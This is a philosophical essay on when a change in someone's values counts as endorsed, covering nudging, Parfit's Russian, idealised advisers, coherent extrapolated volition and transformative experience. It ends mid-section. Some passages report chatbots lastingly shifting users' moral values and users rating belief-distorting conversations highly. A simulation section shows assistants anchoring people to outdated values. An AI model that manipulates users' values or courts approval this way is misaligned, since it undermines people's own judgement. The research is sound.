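# When a Change in Someone's Values Counts as Endorsed by That Person

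## The question and the terms it needs

Parenthood, education, religious conversion, emigration, or a long series of conversations with a chatbot can lead someone to care deeply about things they used to ignore, or to stop caring about things they used to live by. People usually approve of their new values after such a change. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have asked when that approval makes the change the person's own, and when it is just another effect of whatever changed them.

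Nora Ammann, a researcher who has written a series of essays on value change, describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it and dozes through part of a concert with a jazz-loving friend. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He comes to love the music as his friend does. Elsa doesn't care for jazz until she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult uses coercive persuasion, including psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs, to make every member love jazz. Finley has no opinion of jazz. A recommender system (the software that picks what an online platform shows next) keeps showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it.

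Suppose all three are now glad to love jazz. Most people would still say that something went wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's, and would be unsure about Finley's. Their love of jazz can't explain the difference, since it is harmless and all three share it. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel steered the change and could have stopped it. Other writers focus on what the person wanted beforehand or thinks afterwards.

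### Selves that approve of themselves

If we ask the person whether they endorse the change, the answer depends on when we ask. This report calls the person before the change the earlier self and the person after it the later self, without suggesting that these are two people. Elsa's earlier self would presumably have refused the cult's treatment, while her later self is grateful for it, and each judges by the standards that are in dispute.

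Some evidence suggests that people generally approve of the values they have. In *Integrating content and structure aspects of the self*, Roccas, Sagiv and colleagues (2014) asked 337 students about the gaps between how they were and how they would like to be. The gaps were smaller for values than for personality traits. Among 99 high school students, values predicted which traits they wished to change, but traits did not predict any wish to change values. So people seem to use their values to criticize their traits, and seldom the reverse. The students were asked about their current values, not about a change they had been through, but the pattern is what one would expect if people whose values have changed tend to approve of the new ones, however the change came about.

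A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as listing the healthy dishes at the top of a menu. Policymakers use a test proposed by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging. Under this test, a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged would judge themselves better off for it. In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) describes a man who prefers to stay child-free but knows that if he adopted, he would bond with the child and prefer being a parent. The government nudges him into adopting, and afterwards he is glad, so the nudge passes the test. Yet he is glad only because the nudge changed his values, and it seems wrong to let the government do this.

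Thaler and Sunstein's test already includes a good deal of idealisation, which means asking what a person would value or approve of if they were better informed and more reflective. Even with unlimited time to think, all the relevant evidence and no biases, the adoptive father would still approve, because his love for the child isn't a bias or a gap in his information. The test has a further problem if he would also have been content without children. Paul and Sunstein (2025) concede in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test may give no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way.

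Letting the earlier self decide whether a change counts as endorsed raises two problems. As Oxford University Press (2021) summarises the view of Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher who wrote about big decisions, a person weighing such a decision has to rely on their current mindset, which the decision will change. Giving the earlier self a veto would also block a lot of ordinary growing up, and few adults would want to be bound by the priorities they had at nine.

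A formal model makes the structure plain. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves from one situation to the next by acting, to people whose standards can shift. Let $x$ be an event, made up of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. A reward function, written here as $R_\theta(x)$, gives a number for how good that event is. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the standards the person holds at the time. In the ordinary model $\theta$ never changes. Once it can, the same event may get two different scores:

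$$R_\theta(x) \neq R_{\theta'}(x) \quad \text{for some } \theta \neq \theta'.$$

Let $\theta$ be Finley's standards before the videos and $\theta'$ the standards afterwards. An evening at a jazz club is worth little under $\theta$ and a lot under $\theta'$. Each score is correct by its own standards, but someone still has to choose which one counts.

One might hope to get around this by requiring both selves to agree. That would rule out the nudge towards adoption, and Elsa's cult too. But Pettigrew and another philosopher, Krister Bykvist, have each described cases where agreement isn't enough, and Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021) gives a short version. Some invented numbers help here. A woman values being a parent at 10 and staying child-free at 9. If she stays child-free, those numbers won't move. If she becomes a parent, she will value parenthood at 3 and the child-free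 life at 1. Both before and after, she ranks parenthood higher, so both selves approve of a nudge towards it. And yet the nudge takes her from a life she would have valued at 9 to one she values at 3. (Comparing the 9 with the 3 assumes that the two selves score on a common scale, which one could dispute.)

So approval by the earlier self, the later self or even both does not settle whether the person endorses the change. Any answer must also give a reason to prioritize one self or set a condition on how the change happened.

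### Values, preferences and endorsement

The word "value" has several everyday meanings, but here it means a standard, such as honesty, that a person uses to judge what matters across many situations. This definition follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values underlies much of the survey research. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes values as beliefs that are tied to feeling, apply across actions and situations, serve as criteria for judging them, and are ranked by importance in a way that characterises the person. People are rarely aware of their values until two of them conflict.

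A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular options, such as this concert over that film. Some writers on AI use "preference" for anything that produces liking or disliking, including values. Still, the distinction is useful because preferences can change while values stay the same. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, gives the example of someone who wants a yellow box because they believe it contains chocolates. When they learn that the box is empty, they lose interest in it but like chocolate as much as ever.

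By this criterion, a liking for jazz is only a preference at first. It becomes something more when it starts to work as a standard, for instance when Finley begins to choose friends, spend money and judge other people's taste by it. Jazz is a useful example because it is harmless. If the cult had taught Elsa cruelty, one could object to the cruelty without asking how she came by it.

Endorsement is a person's considered approval of a value, or of having come to hold it. The approval has to be considered because people can have an attitude and disown it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, mention people who harbour sexist or racist instincts and wish they didn't. It is harder to say how much consideration is needed. The usual answer is calm reflection with full information, but Franklin and colleagues point out that favouring this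 standard is itself a preference about preferences. Some people feel that their true wants come out in the more emotional parts of their lives.

Endorsement can come at different times, and much of the disagreement is about which time counts.

- **Prospective endorsement** is approval by the earlier self, before the change. Daniel comes close to it: he wants to appreciate jazz, though he can't yet say what there is to appreciate.
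- **Retrospective endorsement** is approval by the later self, once the change has happened. All three of them give it.
- **Stepwise endorsement** is approval of each small stage by the person as they are at that stage. Daniel gives it every time he decides to go to another concert. Finley may give it too, if pressing play on the next video counts as considered approval, which is doubtful.

These can come apart. Someone may happily take every step of a path whose end would have appalled them at the start.

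A person can also endorse a new preference without endorsing how it formed. Elsa could love jazz and still hate what the cult did to her. Franklin and colleagues distinguish a *meta-preference*, which is about which preferences to have, from a *preference-change preference*, which is about how one's preferences form. Pettigrew makes a similar point about nudges. A person who wants to be the author of their own life, mistakes included, may be glad of the choice they made but not at all glad that someone nudged them into it.

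Asking whether someone approves of the method that changed their values doesn't quite remove the puzzle. Open for Debate raises the possibility that someone subjected to subliminal messages or emotional blackmail might come to prize the outcome so highly that they are happy it was done. Similarly, a thorough enough cult would teach its members to approve of its methods as well as its values.

### How far a change goes

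Some people think the change in Elsa, or in a convert or a radical, was too big to be that person's own. Whether they are right depends partly on which of at least three things they mean by "big."

A change in values can mean movement on a scale, which puts a number on how far someone has moved. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) asked people to rate values such as wealth, equality and obedience as guiding principles in their past, present and future lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Someone who goes from 2 to 6 on wealth has moved four points. Across four studies with 934 participants, people saw their own values as changing over time. Their ratings of the past and future were impressions and guesses, so they don't establish how much anyone really changed.

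Ratings on a scale are comparable only if the person understood the item in the same way throughout, and often they didn't. Distance can also mean the number of new concepts someone would need before they could understand the value they will later hold. Ammann observes that nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations towards which they have no attitude yet. In one of Ammann's examples, Clara takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, and later extends it to cover deceiving people without saying anything false. She might rate honesty at 6 both before and after, so the scale would record no change, though she has learned a distinction that now governs how she behaves. Conversely, a man who has always understood what obedience is may go from despising it to prizing it, most of the length of the scale, without acquiring a new concept.

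The remaining sense is centrality, or how much the value has to do with who the person is. If Daniel spends a few evenings a month on jazz, he is the same person with a new interest. A priest who loses his faith may feel that he has become someone else, even if the change required no new concepts. Ammann contrasts shallow values with fundamental ones, and on one reading, fundamental values can change but are less likely to than shallow ones.

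A single event can be large in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, that teach people what they could not have known otherwise and also reshape their core preferences and goals. The change in core preferences and goals is large in the sense of centrality. The new knowledge is close to the conceptual sense of distance but not identical to it, since someone can have the concept of love for years without knowing what love is like.

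### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Other people cause many of the changes in a person's values, by informing, persuading or manipulating them, among other ways. Informing someone means giving them facts and leaving the conclusion to them. Persuading someone means offering reasons for a particular conclusion, which they can weigh and reject. Manipulating someone means influencing them by bypassing or subverting their judgement.

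Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each definition has trouble with some ordinary case. If manipulation had to be hidden, for example, nagging and guilt trips wouldn't count, since the victim can hardly fail to notice them. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will work. Manipulating is also hard to separate from informing, because a person can manipulate someone using only accurate facts by choosing which ones to present. The videos Finley watched could therefore have been manipulative even if every one of them was truthful.

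Conversational AI makes this question pressing because one system can inform, persuade and manipulate within a single chat, and can do so with millions of people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports the effect stated in its title. Ammann's workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, counts it as a failure to cause an illegitimate change in values, but also to hold back a legitimate one, meaning one that comes about in an acceptable way. A system that avoided influencing anyone's values would therefore not be the answer. Developers also train these systems partly on users' ratings, so users' approval affects how the systems behave. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave above-average ratings to the conversations most likely to distort their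 beliefs, value judgements or actions.

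## The view that the values held beforehand decide

On the view that the values held beforehand decide, a change in someone's values counts as endorsed only if their earlier self would have approved of it. Elsa's earlier self would not have approved of how the cult changed her. She is now grateful to the cult's leaders, but on this view they cannot use her gratitude as a defence, because the cult produced it.

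The best argument for this view is an analogy with medical consent. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient who hasn't agreed to it, and also secretly gives them a drug that makes them thankful. Nobody would accept the thanks as permission. The surgeon needed to ask before the operation, because it was the patient's body, and because anyone who can produce consent afterwards can excuse whatever they do. The same seems true of values. When someone sets out to change Elsa's values, only her earlier self is there to ask, and it is her life they propose to alter. Her approval at that point is also the only approval that the change can't have caused.

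The values a person holds before one change are themselves the result of earlier changes. Suppose Elsa has been in a cult for ten years when her sister tries to get her out. On this view, the sister needs the approval of Elsa as she is now, a devoted member, and Elsa refuses. So a rule that would have protected Elsa from the cult's influence now prevents her sister from undoing it. A defender could appeal to the values Elsa had before she joined, but she got those from parents and teachers who didn't ask her approval either. The view needs a reason to choose one earlier set of values over another, or a way to correct the mistakes in them.

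### Parfit's Russian

The best-known case of someone trying to give his present values authority over his future comes from Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

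Normally, the person who received a promise can waive it. If a friend promises, at your request, never to give you cigarettes, begging for one later doesn't release the friend, because addiction clouds your judgement. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. If he can't release his wife, it must be because he is in some sense not the man she made the promise to.

Parfit thinks she could reasonably see it that way. On his account, a person's identity over time consists largely of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. Where these connections are weak, we can speak of successive selves, much as historians divide a country's history into periods. She can then regard the young man as no longer there to release her from her promise, just as a dead friend could not release her from a promise to look after his children.

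This gives the wife a duty to the young man. It doesn't follow that the young man had any authority over the older one, and Parfit's account gives reason to doubt that he did. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. If someone promises that "I, and all my later selves" will help, the later selves can reply that they never agreed.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this against the example. If the older man is so separate from the younger that he can't release the wife from her promise, then the inheritance is his, and the younger man had no right to sign it away. The wife will also have changed over some twenty years, so by the same reasoning her promise may have lapsed. The husband has lost his socialism but not all of his memories, traits and projects, so he presumably keeps some of his right to release her. Beck even argues that since Parfit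 compares the change to a death, and marriage vows end at death, the woman is now the Russian's widow and not the wife mentioned in the document.

Parfit claimed only that his account makes the wife's attitude more plausible, so these complications don't refute him. But they make it harder to use the case to show that earlier values have authority. If the two selves are nearly strangers, the young man is deciding how someone else will live, and if they are closely connected, the older man is the same person changing his mind, which people are usually allowed to do.

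In a reversed version of Parfit's example, a young landowner despises the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him give them anything. Twenty years later their poverty moves him, and he asks her to release him. Few people would want her to refuse, though the promise has the same structure. Some of the sympathy for Parfit's Russian therefore probably comes from his ideals and not from the fact that he held them first. In a later version of Parfit's case, which Beck quotes, the young man calls his future self "corrupted", which assumes that the change is for the worse.

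### A better-informed earlier self

The young Russian might be naive about what the peasants need, or about himself. Many defenders of earlier values therefore rely on what an idealised version of the earlier self would approve, rather than on what that self actually approves.

The philosopher Peter Railton developed a version of this idea as an account of what is good for someone. He starts with a person and the desires they have, gives them full and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, and removes any mistakes in their reasoning. He then asks what this improved person would want the ordinary person to want, since the two are in different situations. A Daniel who already knew everything about jazz would have no use for an introductory course, but he might want the actual Daniel to take one. The improved person is therefore an adviser, and the ordinary person's good is whatever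 the adviser would recommend. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of work by Connie Rosati, a critic of the idea, the adviser needs to understand the possible lives imaginatively as well as intellectually.

A change in values passes this test if the adviser would want the person to go through it. Unlike a simple veto, the test can count growing up as endorsed, since an adviser who knew what adult life was like would presumably want a nine-year-old to outgrow her priorities. The result still depends on whether we idealise the person as they were before the change or after it. The man whom the government nudged into adopting approves even when we idealise him afterwards, but he might not if we idealised him beforehand.

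The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) took idealisation much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he considered what a superintelligent AI should aim for. He began with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision to ask for box A.

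Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more corrects factual mistakes, such as the one about the diamond. Thinking faster covers conclusions that Fred would reach if he had another week or a better brain. Being more the people we wish we were resolves conflicts inside a person. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the murder isn't part of his volition. The extrapolation has people grow up together because they form their values in company, and someone reasoning alone would form different ones. The proposal is "coherent" because the AI acts where the extrapolated wishes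 of many people agree.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to foresee the moral growth that would lead people to condemn some practice that now seems normal, as slavery once did. This is very different from locking in people's present opinions.

He also saw that a volition can end up far from the person it came from. He calls the distance short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained it, medium if he would need long education and argument, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. Between friends, Yudkowsky thinks, only short distances are safe: if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. Even an AI should take a distant self's "stop" more seriously than its "do this". If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a reason to keep people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.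 (Within days he had doubts about building such rules into the AI from the start.)

Growing up is the most troublesome part of the formula for the question of endorsement, because it itself changes a person's values. To extrapolate Elsa's values, we have to decide whether she grows up among her old friends or in the cult, which requires already knowing which changes would be her own. Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation should proceed as people would wish. Elsa would presumably wish to leave out the cult, but then the process meant to correct her present wishes would depend on those wishes, including their gaps and errors.

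### Trouble with the adviser

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. One difficulty, which Rosati also raised, is that no single adviser could hold all the relevant experiences at once. To compare the two lives of the priest who may lose his faith, his adviser has to know what living each one is like. But part of what it is like to be devout may be never having seriously doubted, and an adviser who remembers decades as a contented atheist can't have that experience. The adviser could live each life in turn and have the memory erased in between. That would keep each experience intact, but the adviser couldn't compare the lives because he wouldn't remember both.

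A defender can reply that the adviser doesn't need perfect acquaintance with every life, since people make sensible comparisons with much less. Or there could be several advisers, each of whom knows some of the lives well. If they disagree, perhaps neither life is better for the priest, and a theory shouldn't rank them. These replies give up on answering every case but still answer the clear ones. Elsa's case may no longer be clear, though, because an adviser who vividly understood life in the cult might be converted to it.

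Rosati also questions the improved person's authority, asking why I should care what that person thinks. As Beaulieu (1997) presents Rosati's argument, the theory identifies people with their current motivations, so it can't properly address what kind of person to be. Someone's personal ideals may conflict with what currently moves them. Beaulieu replies that a person's motivations can include their ideals. The young Russian's adviser would then start from his ideal of generosity as well as any taste for comfort he already has. This reply seems right but incomplete, since the adviser would still have to weigh the ideal against the comfort.

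A further objection is that there are many ways to idealise someone, and they may give different answers. A man who reads about factory farming and then spends a year on his uncle's cattle farm might become a vegetarian. If he had spent the year on the farm first, he might have become a rancher, even with the same information. Idealising him also requires choosing how calm he should be, how much he should trust his intuitions against a neat theory, and when he should stop reflecting, but no fact about the world determines which choices are right.

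Letting the man choose the procedure himself may not help, because he may be undecided about that too, or choose badly. Elsa, after ten years in the cult, would probably choose more study of the cult's teachings. Letting the idealised self choose is no better, because almost any procedure could produce someone who approves of it. Elsa's gratitude raised the same problem, which the appeal to earlier values was supposed to avoid.

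The most hopeful reply is that different procedures may reach the same result. Even if they don't, they may agree on enough to be useful. For example, a man's idealised selves could disagree about meat but all reject cruelty for its own sake. Another reply is to treat the idealised selves as ordinary advisers, whom he can listen to or ignore. I find this more realistic, but it leaves the decision with his actual, uninformed self.

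### Anchoring and growth

If people need their earlier self's approval to change their values, they may never be able to outgrow that self. L. A. Paul raises the related challenge that some experiences change people in ways they can't assess in advance. The problem has become a practical one for AI assistants that learn a user's values from past conversations. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that it is unclear what it means to align a system with someone whose preferences change.

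Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated a population of 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. Three things change over time. $V$ is a list of 60 numbers standing for a person's values, $M$ is the assistant's picture of those values, and $E$ is the set of values that would serve the person best in their current surroundings. At each step, the values and the picture update like this:

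$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t) + \text{social influence} + \text{random exploration}$$

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

The assistant pulls the person towards its picture of them with strength $\alpha$, called the alignment strength. The surroundings pull with strength $w$. The assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$. The picture is an average over the past, so it is always somewhat out of date.

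When the surroundings drift, stronger alignment leaves people further behind and worse off. For one person and one assistant in steadily drifting surroundings, leaving out the social and random terms, the person's lag works out at

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right) \text{ steps.}$$

With the study's default values of $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, someone whose assistant exerts no pull is 20 steps behind. They are 40 steps behind when the pull $\alpha$ is at its default of 0.1, and 120 steps behind when it is 0.5. The gap between the person and the assistant's picture of them is 10 steps in all three cases. People in the model decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches them, so they get no warning that the assistant is holding them back.

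Tomašev and colleagues also tried a sudden, extreme shift in the surroundings. People with weakly aligned assistants (an $\alpha$ of 0.1) recovered quickly, while those at 0.5 got stuck and kept using their assistants heavily. Assistants that updated their picture faster did less harm. So did assistants that relaxed their pull whenever a person fell far behind, although a real assistant would need some way to tell what the surroundings required.

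The result depends heavily on how welfare is defined. The model measures a person's welfare by how closely their values, and those of the assistant acting for them, fit their surroundings, so anything that slows adaptation lowers welfare almost by definition. The researchers acknowledge that the surroundings can change for the worse, such as when protection of human rights weakens, and that anchoring could then protect people. If the landowners around Parfit's Russian expect him to keep his estates, he is better off in this model if he loses his ideals.

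The simulated people also have no opinions about how they would like to change, and real people do. An assistant anchored to Daniel's old tastes would have told him to skip the second concert. If it had asked what Daniel himself approved of, it would have sent him along, since he wanted to learn to love the music. So the study is evidence against pulling people back to the values they used to have. It isn't evidence against asking them beforehand which changes they would welcome. (An AI system that goes on maximising its user's initial reward function raises the same issue.)

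Some people who write about AI alignment would go further and say that a person's basic values should never change. Basic values are the things someone cares about for their own sake. Everything else is a means to those, and can change as the person learns more. On this view, the Russian should be free to drop his plan if he discovers that the peasants would be better off under some other arrangement, because he would still care about them. If he stops caring about them, he has lost something he had every reason to protect. Basic values can include values about how the lesser ones should change, so the view allows a good deal of growth.

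This is an attractive way to separate growth from loss, but it requires a list of the person's basic values, and people don't have a ready-made one. Those who hold the view admit that people are confused about which of their values are basic. Finding out would require some kind of idealisation, which again raises the question of which kind. Some of the changes people are most glad of also seem to add a basic value. A father who comes to love his adopted child doesn't love her as a means to an end he had before she arrived. One could insist that he must always have had a more general value, such as love of family, and that she only gave it an object. But if every welcome change is explained this way, the claim that basic values should never change no longer rules anything out.

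## Transformative experience and choosing a change one cannot foresee

Before his daughter arrived, the adoptive father couldn't know what loving her would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that many of life's biggest decisions are like this, and that people can't make them rationally in the way they usually try to.

Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* opens with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*, in which someone gets a single chance to become a vampire. They would gain immortality, strength and intense new senses, but they would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, though only from farm animals. All their friends have already done it and love it, but can't explain why to a human. The person would like to compare the two lives and pick the better one, but they only know what one of them is like. They can't simply trust their friends either, because their friends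 now judge their lives by what vampires want.

Paul's main real-life case is having a first child. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) describes people who decide as parenting guides suggest, by imagining life with and without a child and asking which they would prefer. Her argument against deciding this way goes roughly as follows.

1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, and takes the option with the highest expected value. Rough estimates will do.
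2. In a personal decision like this one, much of an outcome's value depends on what it would be like to live it.
3. Nobody can know what having a child of their own is like until they have one.
4. Someone who doesn't know what an outcome would be like can't rationally put even a rough value on it.
5. So nobody can rationally decide to have a first child, or not to have one, on the basis of what they expect it to be like.

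For the third step, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but when she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Before that, she couldn't have known whether it would delight or terrify her. Paul thinks a childless person is in the same position about having a child, and that babysitting doesn't help much.

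The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. There are rules for deciding when the probabilities are unknown, such as taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but using that rule still requires values for the outcomes. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use the rule because they have had bad fish before and know how much they would mind it. Paul argues that labelling one outcome "I love being a parent" and another "I hate it" doesn't supply these values, because a person who hasn't had the experience can't tell how intense the love or hatred would be, except by a lucky guess.

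Paul doesn't think it is wrong to have children, and people can still decide on other grounds, as they did when they needed an heir or help on the farm. But her argument implies that if someone can't have children and grieves because of what they think parenthood would have been like for them, their grief isn't rational. Paul accepts this implication, though she calls it disturbing.

### Two problems in one choice

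In the vampire case, the person doesn't know what the new life will be like, or whether to judge it by their present values or by the ones it will give them. The first problem comes from what Paul calls epistemic transformation, a change in what the person knows, and the second from personal transformation, a change in what they care about.

Trying durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit that some people love and others find revolting, raises only the first problem. Someone who has never eaten it can't know what it tastes like, but they will judge it by the same standards they had before tasting it.

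The second problem can arise without the first. In a footnote to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become the "boring type" that all his friends had become. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He had predicted the change correctly, so better information wouldn't have removed his difficulty. His earlier self disapproved of the person he would become, but his later self approved. Ullmann-Margalit wonders how anyone could assess whether he chose right: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

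Becoming a parent may bring everything a person feared about it. But according to Oxford University Press, it can also raise the value they put on being a parent until that value outweighs the bad parts of the experience, which they now count for less.

The later self has lived both lives, but it may be no better placed to decide between them than Sobel's adviser, who couldn't hold every experience at once. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions that a transformative experience might also make people lose their knowledge of what things were like for them before.

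### What other people's experience can tell

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) is the best-known reply to Paul on the first problem. It rejects the fourth step because knowing what an experience is like differs from knowing how good it is. Most people have never spent a year in solitary confinement in a maximum-security prison, so they don't know what it is like, but they can be quite sure it is bad.

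To make the same point about good experiences, they imagine a fair with a free attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives people an experience they have almost certainly never had. Thousands of customers have tried it, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary can rationally go in, though she has no idea what will happen inside.

Testimony is only one of their three sources of evidence. People can also watch how others behave. Anyone can see that a dog running up and down a beach is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. People can also reason from similar experiences. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves being around children, and doesn't mind the unpleasant tasks, has some grounds for predicting how he would find parenthood.

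Paul had already considered relying on statistics drawn from other people's reports. The research she cited in 2015 was mixed, but on balance it didn't suggest that parents were happier than people without children. Someone who went by the averages alone might therefore have to stay childless whatever they felt. In Paul's examples, Sally has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against one because of the figures, while Anne has always expected to be miserable as a parent but has a child because, in her case, the figures favour it. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because the women ignore their own feelings.

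On Anne's case, Paul's critics have the stronger argument. As Dougherty and colleagues point out, Anne has learned something about what would satisfy her preferences, so she isn't ignoring them. But she needs to know whether the figures apply to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument about this by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't take the 50% figure as her own chance, and there may be other relevant differences that nobody has identified. Dougherty and colleagues agree that evidence about parenthood is often sparse or messy, but reply that this familiar difficulty also arises when no new kind of experience is involved.

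People may also predict their feelings better than Paul's argument suggests. In a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli that found people were no worse at forecasting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones.

Paul's remaining defence is that a choice made on such evidence isn't authentic, because the person hasn't imagined the life and judged it for themselves. She makes an exception where the science is very clear, as with refusing heroin. Dougherty and colleagues answer that authenticity may require people to aim at satisfying their own preferences, but doesn't restrict how they find out what will satisfy them.

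So I think the first problem is less serious than Paul suggests. The second remains, and it limits what testimony can do. The Mystery Closet is an easy case because nothing in the story suggests that it changes what its customers care about. Suppose instead that everyone who goes in comes out caring about little except closets, and is delighted. Mary would learn from their unanimous praise that she would be pleased afterwards, but she would still have to decide whether she wanted to be pleased by that. Elsa's fellow cult members could give her the same kind of testimony. Dougherty and colleagues recognise that shifting preferences raise a philosophical problem, but treat it as a separate one.

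### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is for a person to ask whether they want to discover what being a parent is like and who they would become, rather than whether they would enjoy it. She calls the value of such a discovery revelatory value. It doesn't depend on the discovery being pleasant, so the person doesn't have to predict how things will turn out. They also choose based on a desire they already have, either to find out or to leave things as they are. The choice can therefore be both rational and their own.

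Few philosophers have accepted Paul's proposal to base such choices on the value of discovery. Villiger reports two objections that draw on Paul's own reasoning. First, Paul argued that the unknown quality of an experience might be so good or so bad that it outweighs every value a person can assess in advance, but then it might also outweigh the value of discovery. Second, it is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If it depends on how the discovery feels, the person can't know it beforehand. If it doesn't, it is one more consideration of the kind that Paul thought couldn't settle such a choice by itself.

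Revelation also does little to help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and joining a monastery, because both would reveal something. Having a child out of curiosity also seems to disregard the child. The philosopher Agnes Callard holds that people can instead work towards a value they only dimly grasp, as Daniel did with jazz.

Curiosity can explain why someone chose an experience, but it is weak evidence that they endorse the result. Suppose Elsa had joined the cult because she wanted to see who she would become. She would have approved of finding out without yet being able to approve of the result. Her curiosity also wouldn't make the cult's drugs and coercion a good way to acquire a love of jazz.

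### Opting, converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit doubted that decision theory applies to such choices. She compared the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or outer space. Choosing between identical boxes of corn flakes is too small a decision for the theory, because the shopper has nothing to deliberate about and just picks one. Big decisions also fall outside its scope, because they change the person whose preferences the theory takes as given.

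She distinguished three ways such turns happen. People *opt* when they knowingly make a choice that will transform them and that they can't reverse, and remain aware of the alternative they rejected. The man who feared becoming boring opted. People *convert* when they adopt a new outlook, such as a religion or communism, or abandon one. People *drift* when they take a series of small steps without ever facing the large decision the steps add up to. Two people might have coffee, then dinner, and decades later find that the relationship has changed nearly everything they care about.

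These differences matter for prospective endorsement because someone who opts has at least considered the change and decided to make it, while someone who drifts may never have asked whether they wanted to end up where they did. Finley's path from the first jazz video to obsession looks much more like drifting than opting.

Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people facing a big decision should try to act reasonably, even if they can't act rationally in the decision theorist's sense. They can make a smaller break with their present life and keep a way back open, for example by moving in with a partner before marrying. This advice is sensible and deals well with ignorance, but it deals less well with changing values. A year of living together may itself alter what each partner wants from marriage, so they may end the trial with somewhat different values from those that led them to try it.

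Ruth Chang offers another response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, they can commit themselves to one option and so make themselves someone for whom it is the rational one. This might explain how a choice can be authentic even when the person can't foresee how it will change them. But someone who commits to becoming a parent does so before they have a parent's values, and the commitment can't show that they would approve of all of those values.

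### Giving each self a weight

Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) starts from the case of someone who is considering marriage and knows that they will prefer to be single if they marry and to be married if they stay single. Bykvist concludes, among other things, that the preferences someone would have had in a life they never led are irrelevant. The preference for single life that marriage would produce doesn't count in favour of staying single, because a person who stays single never comes to have it.

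In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist points out that if preferences set the standard of well-being, and a person's preferences would differ between the lives with and without the change, there is no stable standard for comparing those lives. In that case, the person cannot choose simply by asking which self would be better off.

Pettigrew tries to use both selves' standards. He wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018 manuscript, published as a book in 2019) after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In a later summary of the book, he proposes treating himself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. Each self scores the outcomes, each score gets a weight, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted total. Someone who doesn't know what their future values will be can use evidence about how other people's values changed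 to estimate the probability of each possibility.

A simple example has one earlier self and one later self, whose values differ because of the change.

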